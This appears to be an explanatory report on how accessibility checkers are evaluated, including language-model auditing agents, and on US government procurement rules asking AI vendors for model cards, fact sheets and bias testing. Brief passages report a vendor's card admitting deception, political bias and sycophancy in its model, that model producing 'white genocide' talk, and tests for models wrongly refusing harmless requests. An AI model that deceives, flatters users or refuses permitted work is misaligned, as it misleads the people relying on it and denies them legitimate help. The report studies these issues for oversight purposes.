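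Equal Entry's *A Comparison of Automated Testing Tools for Digital Accessibility* describes a test designed to avoid counting repeated faults. The firm built a 31-page demonstration shop, fixed its existing faults, and planted 104 new ones, each occurring only once, with at least one for every relevant criterion. Six well-known scanners each found between 4 and 11 of them, or 3.8% to 10.6%. They also raised between 2 and 474 false alarms each, and four scanners raised more false alarms than they found faults. This design gives rare kinds of fault far more weight than they have on ordinary websites, which is why the percentages are so much lower than Deque's. Evinced, which makes a rival tool, paid for the study and kept its own product out of it.

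Equal Entry could not publish which checker produced which results, because most of the checkers' licences forbid users to publish comparative tests. A buyer who relies on a checker to verify a vendor's claims therefore has to take the checker vendor's own claims largely on trust.

Deque's percentage is a reasonable guide for planning repairs but much less useful for verification, because Section 508 applies criterion by criterion. A product can meet the contrast criterion and still be impossible to operate from a keyboard. The percentage is also a share of only the faults that Deque's software or auditors found, so the true figure would be lower if both missed any.

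### Checkers that use language models

Fixed rules cannot judge meaning, but a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text and often images, can at least try to. It can compare a photograph with its text alternative and, if given control of a browser, press Tab and record where the highlight goes. In autumn 2026, two research groups published tests of language-model checkers they had built themselves.

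*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) starts from expert audits of 11 platforms for scholarly publications, the kind of product that the librarians had tested. The researchers wrote instructions for 40 criteria and assigned each criterion to an agent, a language model that chooses and carries out its own actions. The agents could query the page's code, take screenshots, measure contrast and operate the controls. The test set had 250 items, each pairing one page with one criterion. The auditors had reported a fault in 78 of them. For comparison, the researchers also ran axe-core, the open-source engine behind Deque's figures, and a language model that received a picture and an outline of the page but could not operate it.

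| Checker | Faults found, out of 78 | Share of its reports that matched the audits |
|---|---|---|
| axe-core | 28 (36%) | 90% |
| Language model without controls | 52 (67%) | 61% |
| Agents with controls | 67 (86%) | 56% |

Axe-core and the agents differed most on keyboard use. The auditors had found ten items where a control did not work from the keyboard or trapped the user. Axe-core detected none of these, and the agents detected nine. Of the eight faults in text alternatives, axe-core found one and the agents found six.

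The agents' correctness is probably higher than 56%. Mishra and colleagues counted a criterion as satisfied whenever the auditors had not mentioned it, but an auditor may not have tested that page for it. Of the agents' 53 unmatched reports, the researchers marked 27 as possible faults that the audits had left out. If all 27 were real, correctness would rise to 78%, but no independent reviewer has examined them. The agents are also less consistent than fixed rules. When the researchers repeated a run with the same model, nine of the 250 verdicts changed.

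A month later, Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues (2026), in *InterA11y*, reported far fewer false alarms on a narrower task. They chose ten criteria that usually need manual testing, broke each into specific questions, and gave the model 46 tools for gathering evidence, including a simulated screen reader. Experts labelled 197 elements from 54 real web pages and found faults in 107 of those elements. The system found 79% of the faulty elements on average, and 93% of its reports were correct. It did best on text alternatives and the wording of links, where it missed almost nothing. It found only about half of the faults in keyboard use, and half of those in cues and feedback, such as an error message that a screen reader fails to announce.

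These results show that software can now often judge whether a text alternative suits its image, long the standard example of a task for humans. With the cheapest model, this costs less than a cent per element, so software can check far more images than any human tester could.

Mishra's test set, however, contained faults under only 15 of the 40 criteria, so it doesn't measure how many faults the agents would miss under the other 25. Both groups used saved copies of pages, and Zhong and colleagues excluded videos and anything that depended on a live server. Buyers therefore still have little evidence about how well these systems test captions or purchases that take several screens.

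False alarms also limit what the agents can prove. The agents reported a fault in 53 of the 172 items where the auditors had listed none. At that rate, a flawless page tested against the 38 criteria in Section 508 would draw about 12 false alarms, or about 7 if all the disputed reports were right. A buyer would need a knowledgeable person to sort through them and would almost never see a clean result.

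### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose a checker finds each fault with probability 0.38, the best completeness in Vigo's benchmark, and never raises a false alarm. It then misses each fault with probability 0.62. If the misses are independent, a product with three faults scans clean with probability 0.62 × 0.62 × 0.62, or about 0.24.

A buyer looking at a clean scan needs to know the reverse, how likely the product is to have faults anyway. That depends on how common faulty products are. Suppose that 80% of products have three faults and the rest have none. Out of 1,000 products:

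- 800 are faulty, and about 191 of these scan clean.
- 200 are sound, and all of them scan clean.

Of the 391 clean scans, 191 (49%) belong to faulty products. A clean scan therefore lowers the chance that a product has faults from 80% to about even. The inputs are invented, but the 80% is, if anything, too low, since the librarians found faults in nearly every product they tested.

The assumption of independence also makes a clean scan look like stronger evidence than it is. A checker with no rule for keyboard order misses every fault in keyboard order. If all three faults in each faulty product were of that kind, every product would scan clean and the chance of faults would stay at 80%. A buyer's scan also adds little if the vendor has already run the same checker and fixed whatever it flagged. A different tool would be more informative.

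In theory, a more complete checker would help a great deal. If it found 86% of faults, as the agents did, only about two of the 800 faulty products would pass the scan, and the chance that a product that passed had faults would drop to 1%. But 86% is an average over many kinds of fault. If each faulty product's three faults all concerned keyboard use and the checker found half of such faults, 100 faulty products would pass alongside the 200 sound ones, and a product that passed would have a one-in-three chance of being faulty.

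A scan can disprove a claim of conformance but can't confirm one, because a single real fault disproves a rating of "Supports", while a clean scan may have missed faults. Checkers also raise false alarms, so somebody should look at the flagged element first, but that takes only a minute.

### Perfect scores and a promise of compliance

Some checkers reduce their findings to a score. Lighthouse, a free tool from Google that also runs on axe-core, scores a page out of 100. A page could satisfy every rule behind the score and still be unusable. A developer could easily give every picture the text alternative "picture", name every button "button", and add a script that cancels each key press. The page would pass the rules that check for text alternatives and button names, and a checker that never presses a key would not detect that the keyboard had stopped working.

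Something similar can happen without any dishonesty. If a manager asks for a score of 100, staff will start with the faults that lower the score, and the quickest way to fix a missing text alternative is to type any word at all. The score then rises, but a blind reader gains nothing. A contract that requires a minimum score would give vendors the same incentive.

Other companies have sold software that promises to repair a site automatically. accessiBe offered a plug-in called accessWidget for its customers' websites. The law firm Fredrikson quotes an advertisement promising "ADA and WCAG compliance in 48 hours for only $490 per year". The ADA is the Americans with Disabilities Act, under which people can sue businesses over inaccessible websites. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced a complaint against accessiBe over its claims for this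 "AI-powered" tool. It alleged that the plug-in had failed on some sites to make basic components such as menus, headings, tables and images conform to WCAG, and that accessiBe had presented paid-for articles and reviews as independent opinions.

accessiBe settled for $1 million. The final order of April 21, 2025, as Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims* explains, bars it from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website conform to WCAG or keep it that way. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on the allegations.

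accessiBe's claim was unusually easy to attack because it covered every website, so a few failures were enough to contradict it. A vendor that enters "Partially Supports" in an ACR makes no such sweeping promise. The limits of checking apply to automatic repair as well, since software cannot reliably correct a misleading text alternative that it cannot recognize as misleading. The customers bore much of the risk. According to Fredrikson, people have sued scores of companies that used accessiBe, alleging that their websites were inaccessible, much as a federal agency answers for a product it bought on a vendor's assurance.

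### Testing by trained people

Federal agencies have tried to make human testing more uniform. *How to Test Websites for Accessibility*, a government guide, says that agencies used to get different results when they tested against the same standard. They could not share their findings, and vendors received contradictory instructions. Officials responded with two documents. One of them, the ICT Testing Baseline, sets out what any test of information and communication technology must cover to establish conformance with Section 508. It names no tools and gives no step-by-step procedure. Agencies should use it to write their own test processes, according to GSA's *ICT Testing Baseline*.

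The best-known process that follows the Baseline is Trusted Tester, from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Testers follow prescribed steps, using approved tools to inspect a page's code and behaviour, and decide whether each requirement passes or fails. For example, a tool might display an image's text alternative beside it, and the tester judges whether the two match. Agencies that adopt the process accept results only from DHS-certified testers, according to *DHS Trusted Tester Process & Certification Program*.

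The DHS course is free, but it takes time. *DHS Trusted Tester Program Updates* estimates 40 to 80 hours for someone new to it, while Bureau of Internet Accessibility's *What is "Trusted Tester"?* gives about 85 hours and a final exam pass mark of 90. An agency then has to pay for the testing, and a thorough manual audit of one website can take days. This is a serious obstacle for short-staffed departments like Housing and Urban Development. Agencies can save some money by sharing results, which was one reason for having a common process.

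DHS's *About This Document* describes a certified tester as someone who can provide "accurate and repeatable" results, but research on expert testers in general gives reason for caution. WCAG 2.0 was supposed to contain only requirements on which at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators would agree. *Is accessibility conformance an elusive property?* (Brajnik, Yilmaz and Harper, 2012) tested whether they do. Agreement was closer to 70%, according to a Bugs Become Features article of the same title, which suggests that discussion among the evaluators might raise it.

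*Testability and validity of WCAG 2.0* reports a study of 22 experts and 27 non-experts in which about half of the criteria fell short of 80% agreement.

| Evaluators | True problems missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 32% | 20% |
| Non-experts | 49% | 42% |

An expert's clean result is still much stronger evidence that a product is sound than a checker's. Of the same 1,000 invented products, an expert who misses each fault with probability 0.32 would pass about 26 of the 800 faulty ones and all 200 sound ones. A product the expert passed would have a 12% chance of being faulty, compared with 49% for one the checker passed.

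Those experiments came before the current version of Trusted Tester, which DHS opened to trainees in October 2018, so they don't measure how much its prescribed steps reduce disagreement. Narrow questions do seem to reduce it. When Zhong and colleagues prepared their test of InterA11y, they had two people judge each of 211 page elements against a single criterion, and the two judgments differed for only 14 elements, or 7%. A vendor can more easily dispute a failed rating based on a general verdict about its website than one based on a named button, a prescribed step and a recorded result.

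## Model cards and fact sheets in AI procurement

Accessibility testers work from the same published list of criteria, though they sometimes disagree about a verdict. Buyers of AI have no such list, but federal agencies must still decide whether the language models they buy are truthful and politically neutral. Since December 2025, White House policy has been for them to ask the vendor for the information they need to decide.

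### What the White House tells agencies to request

The policy is the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum usually cited by its number, M-26-04. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies manage their spending, wrote it to carry out an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models:

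- Truth-seeking: the model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: the model must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

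Every new solicitation for a language model must include contract terms on these principles. It must also ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate uses of the model from inappropriate ones
- "model, system, and/or data cards", in which the developer describes the model, the whole product or the training data
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
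- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general e-mail inbox is enough

Of the four, only the cards are likely to contain evidence about how the model behaves, and OMB does not prescribe their contents. It says cards "often" include a summary of the training process, the risks identified and some benchmark scores, and that vendors seldom produce all three types of card.

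An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, for example when the public will use the model directly. The optional disclosures include the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything), the kinds of output that filters block, and the use of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They also include training that took place abroad, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, changes by a vendor that did not develop the model, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. An agency that considers the minimum sufficient could therefore buy a model under a policy about bias without seeing any bias test results.

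OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers set during training that determine a model's output. Agencies often buy a model through a reseller, which can pass on only what the developer is willing to share, and OMB tells agencies to take this into account when they apply the requirements.

The memorandum does not cover national security systems, models under free open-source licences, or AI that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. They should also label the requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. The policy expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB renews it. Crowell & Moring's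 *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out that OMB bans no particular model and requires only that vendors supply information.

### How the Energy Department applied it

Each agency has to turn the principles into contract language. The Department of Energy did so on May 8, 2026, in a letter to its contracting officers titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Staff who want to buy an AI system must first assess its likely impact. The solicitation should then set minimum accuracy thresholds and require a plan for testing bias, neither of which is in OMB's four-item minimum.

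The attached contract clause also makes one of the principles easier to check. OMB forbids developers to encode partisan judgements "intentionally", and an outsider can hardly prove intent. The Department of Energy requires that the system not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour. An official could test that by asking the model matched questions about two parties and comparing the answers.

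Other parts of the clause are harder to enforce. The contractor warrants that it developed the system using "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual output. A false answer from the system would not break that promise, because a reasonable process can still produce errors. The contractor must describe the characteristics of its data only "where reasonably knowable".

The contractor also does most of the checking. It runs the bias evaluations, gives the government a summary on request, and checks once a year that the system still complies. According to the letter's guidance for contracting officers, vendors must support independent testing, but the clause does not provide for an independent tester. The clause is also unclear about who writes the tests, which it describes as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites".

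The clause requires the contractor to give written notice before it makes a material change to the model, its training data or its safety policies that is likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety. This addresses a problem that accessibility reports have never solved, because the agency at least learns that its earlier evidence may be out of date. If the contractor breaks the clause and does not fix the breach, the department can withhold payment, suspend features or terminate the contract.

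OMB wants information about language models even when they come inside other software, but the Energy Department applies its letter only where AI is a "predominant function" of the purchase. For now, the department also excludes its management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of its national laboratories.

### The fact sheet for states and cities

State and local governments started asking AI vendors for information earlier. The City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* says that vendors hesitated when city staff asked about privacy and data use, and that other governments had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 to form what became the GovAI Coalition. In March 2024 the coalition published the AI FactSheet, a form for vendors that it compares to the "nutrition facts" on a food label.

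The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 open-ended questions, which the vendor answers in text boxes. They cover the system's purpose, training and test data, performance, biases, and the conditions under which it works badly. One asks whether people with disabilities can use the system and whether anyone has assessed it against a standard, so a vendor could answer it with an accessibility conformance report (ACR). *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coalition has grown to more than 600 public bodies and that over 300 use the form. The coalition also drafted a contract addendum that obliges the vendor to complete an accurate FactSheet and keep it accurate (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

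### What an accessibility report has that a card lacks

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a structured document that they hoped would expose the value judgements in a model's design and tell people about its behaviour, limits and proper uses. The same year, IBM researchers proposed fact sheets for AI services and described them as "supplier's declarations of conformity", the type of statement that ITI had in mind for the accessibility conformance report (ACR). A supplier can make such a declaration only if there is a standard to conform to.

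| | ACR | AI FactSheet | Card under M-26-04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Name, and version if available | Vendor and system name, no field for version | Developer decides |
| Date | Report date | No field | Developer decides |
| Testing | Field for evaluation methods | Questions about test data and conditions | Developer decides |
| Requirements | Fixed public list | Topics to write about | None |
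| Rating scale | Standard ratings for each criterion | None | None |
| Known faults | Remarks beside each rating | Questions about bias, errors and poor conditions | "Often" includes identified risks |
| Changes | GSA advises that any update may need a new report | Question about how updates work | Agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures |
| Pass mark | Every applicable criterion | None | None |

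The fixed list makes omissions visible, so a clerk can see when a vendor has left the row for captions blank. But if a model card does not mention political bias, the reader cannot tell whether the developer tested for it and found a problem, found none, or never tested.

A pass mark makes it possible to disprove a vendor's claim. One image without an adequate text alternative can disprove a "Supports" rating for text alternatives. One false answer does not show that a model has failed to be truth-seeking, because every model makes some mistakes and OMB does not specify how many are too many. An agency can set its own limit, as the Energy Department tells its staff to do for accuracy, but a vendor may then have to meet a different threshold for every customer.

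Unlike an ACR, the FactSheet has no space for the version that the answers describe. It includes a question about how often the vendor updates its models, but a buyer could not tell from the form whether the vendor had delivered the model described.

### Ten claims about one model

Model cards contain many specific claims, and a buyer can check some of them. OpenAI is a useful example because it sells to the federal government. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) lists it among the suppliers on USAi.gov, a government platform for AI models. The claims below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its launch page for the same model, *GPT-6 Astra*, and its safety overview. The claim about hacking is as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). "Aligned" means, roughly, that a model behaves as its developers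 intend.

| How to check | Claim | What the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public sources | Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | The organizer's published results |
| Public sources | It has helped to solve long-open mathematical problems | The published proofs |
| Querying the model | It handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without refusing more harmless ones | Both models and a set of test requests |
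| Querying the model | It is safer than Sol when a user asks it to carry out something harmful, such as fraud | Both models, with tools they can operate |
| Querying the model | It applies limits for users under 18 more consistently | Test accounts with different ages |
| Inside access | It responds more safely to difficult requests taken from real use | The private requests and both models' answers |
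| Inside access | OpenAI built some of its alignment tests after training the model | Dated internal records |
| Inside access | Its hacking ability meets OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold | The company's test records and a model without safeguards |
| Too vague | It is the most intelligent and best-aligned model in the world | An agreed definition |
| Too vague | It is the most advanced model for professional work | An agreed definition |

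The mathematics score is the easiest to check, because an outside research group, Epoch AI, runs FrontierMath, but it is of little use to an agency that wants a model to summarize benefit applications. The claim about open problems can be only partly checked, because mathematicians can confirm that a proof is correct but cannot tell from it how much of the work the model did.

Checking a vendor's claims by querying the model takes more work than it appears to, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose an agency sends 200 harmless requests to each of two models, Sol and Astra, and Sol refuses 20 while Astra refuses 12. If the two models were equally likely to refuse, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven, so the result is only weak evidence that Astra is better. With 2,000 requests to each model and the same proportions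 refused, chance would almost never produce such a gap. Tests with harmful requests may breach the vendor's acceptable use policy, so the agency would want permission before sending them.

All three claims compare the new model with the old one. A model can be safer than its predecessor and still not safe enough for a benefits office. An agency would do better to set its own limit, such as no more than one wrongful refusal in 100 requests from the public, and test the model against it.

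OpenAI could let buyers check some of the claims that otherwise need inside access. If it published a sample of the difficult requests with both models' answers, outsiders could judge whether the new answers were safer, though they would have to trust that the sample was representative. The claim about hacking is easier to believe without proof because OpenAI is admitting that the model is dangerous, although a reputation for power may also help sell it.

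Small changes in wording can move a claim from one category to another. As Hickok notes, OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5 describes its training data as "diverse datasets", including public information from the internet, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. A competitor could write the same about almost any large model. If OpenAI had listed its five largest sources by volume, an auditor with access to the records could check the list.

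OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026 and revised it six days later. Among other changes, it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, warning customers that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". An agency that filed the first version would not have the expanded warning, so buyers should record the date of any card they rely on.

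### What the documents leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of disclosure. It scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, on 100 indicators of whether a company discloses a particular fact. Two people scored each company on every indicator, and they agreed 89% of the time before discussing their differences. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

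Companies disclosed least about how they had built their models, averaging 9.2 points out of 34 on data, computing power and other inputs. They averaged 13.8 out of 30 on the model itself and 17.8 out of 36 on its distribution and use. Five of the six companies on Hickok's list of USAi.gov suppliers are in the index. Four of those five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google) earned no points for disclosing the size and make-up of their training data or letting outsiders examine it.

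None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model that has already seen the test questions and answers may be remembering them, which would make its score a poor guide to how it handles new questions. A buyer who reads only the card cannot tell whether this happened.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop exaggerates any real decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that the researchers replaced many indicators and raised the standard for several others. Only 30% of the companies they approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier, and the researchers had to compile reports for six of the 13 companies themselves. Companies gained an average of almost ten points by discussing their first scores with the researchers, so a low score partly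 reflects unwillingness to take part. The index measures only whether a company discloses something, so IBM's 95 does not establish that its disclosures are true or that its model is good.

Some of the information missing from model cards is available in other documents. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined 26 code-writing models for evidence on 20 aspects of how ethically their developers had obtained the training material. The model cards alone had no evidence for 55% of the combinations of model and aspect. Following the references to other documents reduced that to 34%. Technical papers were the best source for ten of the 20 aspects, and cards for only four. OMB's minimum does not include technical papers, so an agency that reads only the card may miss information the developer has already published.

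Studies that check whether model cards mention a topic can give a more favorable picture than studies that check for specific facts. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared cards with ethical guidelines and found that the cards consistently contained information about the quality of training and evaluation data, processes and results. They contained much less about how developers keep a model accurate after release. A sentence about "diverse datasets" may count as covering training data, but it would earn few points in the transparency index.

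The companies that fill in FactSheets are often much smaller, and many build on someone else's model. Kuehnert and colleagues collected 39 completed sheets and had two experts score how much each disclosed, from 1 to 3. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, where 16 sheets earned the top score. On training data, 22 earned the lowest. One vendor described its data as "tens of thousands of images". Another wrote "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which is almost the same phrase as in OpenAI's GPT-5 card.

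Of the 39 sheets, 21 gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Some vendors reported a figure, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test. None had used a public dataset, so a buyer could not have repeated any of the evaluations.

These 39 vendors had dealings with a responsible AI coalition, and other vendors may well disclose less. The experts scored how much information the vendors gave and did not test the products, so the study cannot show how many answers were false. The coalition's reviewers mostly check that a sheet is complete, as GSA's validator does for OpenACR files.

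### The Grok cards

xAI, which shared last place in the transparency index, agreed in September 2025 to supply its Grok models to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency. By Hickok's account, the company released Grok 4 without a system card. It later published a model card that acknowledged deception, political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but gave no meaningful detail about what it was doing to reduce them. The card for the next version, Grok 4.1, does not contain the word "bias".

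xAI may still test for bias even though its newer model card doesn't use the word, and it may have covered the subject under another name. But a buyer could learn from the earlier card what to ask about. If an agency compared the two cards the way the official in the earlier example compared accessibility ratings, the newer model would look cleaner because its developer had admitted less. Either card would satisfy OMB's minimum, which requires a card but no mention of bias.

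Hickok reviews other evidence about the product itself. She belongs to a coalition of civil society groups that warned OMB that Grok had produced talk of a "white genocide" in South Africa and echoed Holocaust denial. An agency can use these answers to choose specific questions to put to the model it has bought. However, a handful of notorious answers cannot establish how often a model fails, and the government's version may differ from the public one.

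### Do independent tests confirm the scores?

The closest AI counterpart to DeLancey's comparison of reports and products is a database of benchmark results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks from developers, leaderboards and independent testers. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. That party was often an independent tester, but buyers can still seldom compare a developer's score with someone else's.

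Where different organizations had measured the same thing, 94 of 181 groups of results (52%) differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The researchers also give a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all combinations that more than one party had reported. The rate of disagreement therefore depends heavily on which comparisons one counts, and neither figure is an error rate for developers. Two honest testers can get different scores because they phrased the questions differently or allowed the model longer answers. The 5% threshold also does not account for ordinary variation between runs.

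A buyer needs the test settings to find out why two scores differ. *EvalCards* (2025) recommends that developers report the benchmark, the score, how they calculated it and the prompts they used. They should also say whether a test used images or only text and which languages it covered, since a buyer cannot tell from a claim of support for many languages which ones were tested.

Few reports come close to this. Reuel and colleagues looked for two basic settings, the limit on answer length and the "temperature", which controls how much the answers vary. For tests of agents, they also looked for the test's plan and limits. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of these items. For the 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' contained none. The database may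 miss settings that a developer published in a long PDF, so the true gap could be smaller. Even so, anyone repeating a developer's test from this record would have to guess the settings.

DeLancey could test most of her vendors' ratings with an automatic checker because the criteria were public and she had access to the products. For AI products, there is strong evidence that vendors' documents are incomplete, but much less is known about how often their claims are false.

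### Self-evaluation, flexibility and trade secrets

Hickok, whose organization campaigns for stricter AI policy, objects that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves. They choose the benchmarks, run them, report the scores and benefit if the scores are high. She argues that OMB's earlier memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, required independent evaluation, but that M-26-04 does not mention it. Because OMB does not specify how detailed a card must be, she expects some vendors to supply generic answers. The FactSheets suggest she is right, since many vendors gave such answers even to direct questions.

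She is more worried about existing contracts, and this complaint is also strong. Most of the large developers already had federal contracts when the memorandum appeared. xAI's was to run for 18 months, until about March 2027. If the government waits until then to add the new terms, the memorandum will lapse only nine months later.

Other parts of the critique are weaker. OMB describes the new memorandum as a complement to M-25-22, so an agency can still insist on independent evaluation under M-25-22. Hickok also objects that complaints about bad answers go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. OMB does require a channel to the vendor, but it also tells agencies to set up their own process for staff to report violations. It does not guarantee such a process for members of the public who use a government chatbot.

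The argument for flexibility is that agencies use these models in different ways. OMB gives the example of a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, for which truthfulness probably matters more than political neutrality. A fixed list of tests might force that tool's vendor to produce evidence nobody needs. But the list could simply let vendors mark a test "Not Applicable" where the buyer can see it, as the ACR does for its criteria.

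Flexibility is easier to defend when vendors lack the information. Companies that build on a model such as GPT-4 told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not describe its training data because the developer had never disclosed it to them. A strict requirement to describe that data would shut out these companies or tempt them to guess. But they can still test their own products, even if another company made the model.

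Vendors also worry about revealing trade secrets. Small companies told Kuehnert and colleagues that anything they write to a government may become public under freedom of information laws and reach a competitor. One declined to describe its methods because "that's our edge". This is a good reason to withhold weights, training techniques and perhaps dataset details, but not the result of an accuracy test or the settings used to run it, which would reveal very little to a competitor. IBM's score of 95 also shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business, although a firm that sells mainly to other businesses may gain more from openness than one that sells to consumers.

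*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers may disclose selectively but argues that this is harder to sustain when a model card has to agree with the developer's use policy and licence. Cross-checking these documents can expose contradictions, as it did in TeachingBooks' report, but not an error that the developer has repeated in all three. The paper also recommends outside audits.

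Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments to treat a FactSheet as the start of a conversation. When one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", a buyer could have asked who the reviewers were, what they looked for and how often they overruled the system. One city official got fuller answers from a vendor that "felt safe in the relationship". OMB's approach discourages this openness, because a vendor that could lose its contract over a material statement has good reason to have a lawyer read the card first. The lawyer may well remove an accuracy figure that a buyer could test and substitute a promise of "reasonably designed processes".

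## Government tests of bias, truthfulness and safety

An agency that distrusts a vendor's card can test the model for itself. Since October 19, 2026, a clause in GSA contracts for language models (552.239-7001 in GSA's purchasing regulation) has given the government the right to run automated tests on the system its staff use. The vendor must also warn officials of harmful changes and try to let them examine a new model before removing the old one.

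### What the clause gives the buyer

GSA published two drafts of its AI contract clause, in March and June 2026, before it issued the final version as a "class deviation". This kind of policy takes effect without formal rulemaking and lasts until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a rule. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* by the FedScoop reporter Will (2026). According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the clause covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a "material feature" and handles government data. A contractor that uses a model only on its internal systems is exempt.

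Under paragraph (j), the government may run its own benchmarks on the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for government users. Its tests may cover "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". An agency's chatbot usually combines a model with a system prompt, filters and perhaps a search of the agency's documents, any of which can change an answer. Testing the deployed system lets officials examine the combination their staff rely on.

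The government needs the vendor's help to test an AI product. The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contractors to provide the tools and interfaces for automated testing. Zava (2026), a technology writer, notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the final clause calls for "best efforts". Zava advises buyers to try the testing route during a pilot, because a demonstration on a separate copy of the model would not show how the working service behaves.

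Paragraph (i) requires the contractor to notify the agency within seven calendar days of identifying a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety limits, or makes the answers worse or less truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any harm the contractor found. Because the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the problem, the agency may have been using the altered model for months before it is notified, and a contractor that never measures bias won't identify an increase to report.

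Before it replaces a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. Officials can then send the same prompts to both. If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor need only pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. Zava gives a recent example. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Those 61 days are long enough for a 30-day trial if the agency has already written its tests. OpenAI had planned to shut down Evals, its tool for running such tests, on November 30 as well.

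A contractor that builds on another company's model can show that it complies with the clause by passing the terms to subcontractors, collecting attestations from them and documenting its own checks. An agency may therefore receive an attestation that relies on another company's attestation. Testing the product directly is a way to avoid relying on either.

### From "ensure" to "reasonable efforts"

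GSA had more trouble deciding what vendors should promise. M-26-04 directs agencies to include truth-seeking and ideological neutrality in their contracts, and GSA's first two drafts included both. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the March and June wording.

| Version | Strength of the promise | Wording on neutrality |
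|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | "commercial efforts to ensure" | The system must be neutral and nonpartisan and must not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" |
| June 2026 | "ensure" | The draft bans favouring "ideological dogma" in general, and lists ways of introducing it, such as the choice of training data or the system prompt |
| Final | "reasonable efforts" | The vendor must aim for accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity; the ban on partisan or ideological judgements is gone |

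The June draft would have held vendors to a result that nobody knows how to guarantee. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that language models are inherently probabilistic and that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too vague to turn into technical measures. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argues in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors that only build on other firms' models cannot guarantee a model's neutrality and often learn of changes only if the developer publishes release notes. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, urged GSA to withdraw the proposal, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

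The final wording pleased several critics. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman said "Hallelujah" and took the changes as a sign of how unworkable the neutrality requirement is. But the executive order behind that requirement remains in force. Agencies can still ask vendors how they test for compliance with the "unbiased AI principles", and officials may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant.

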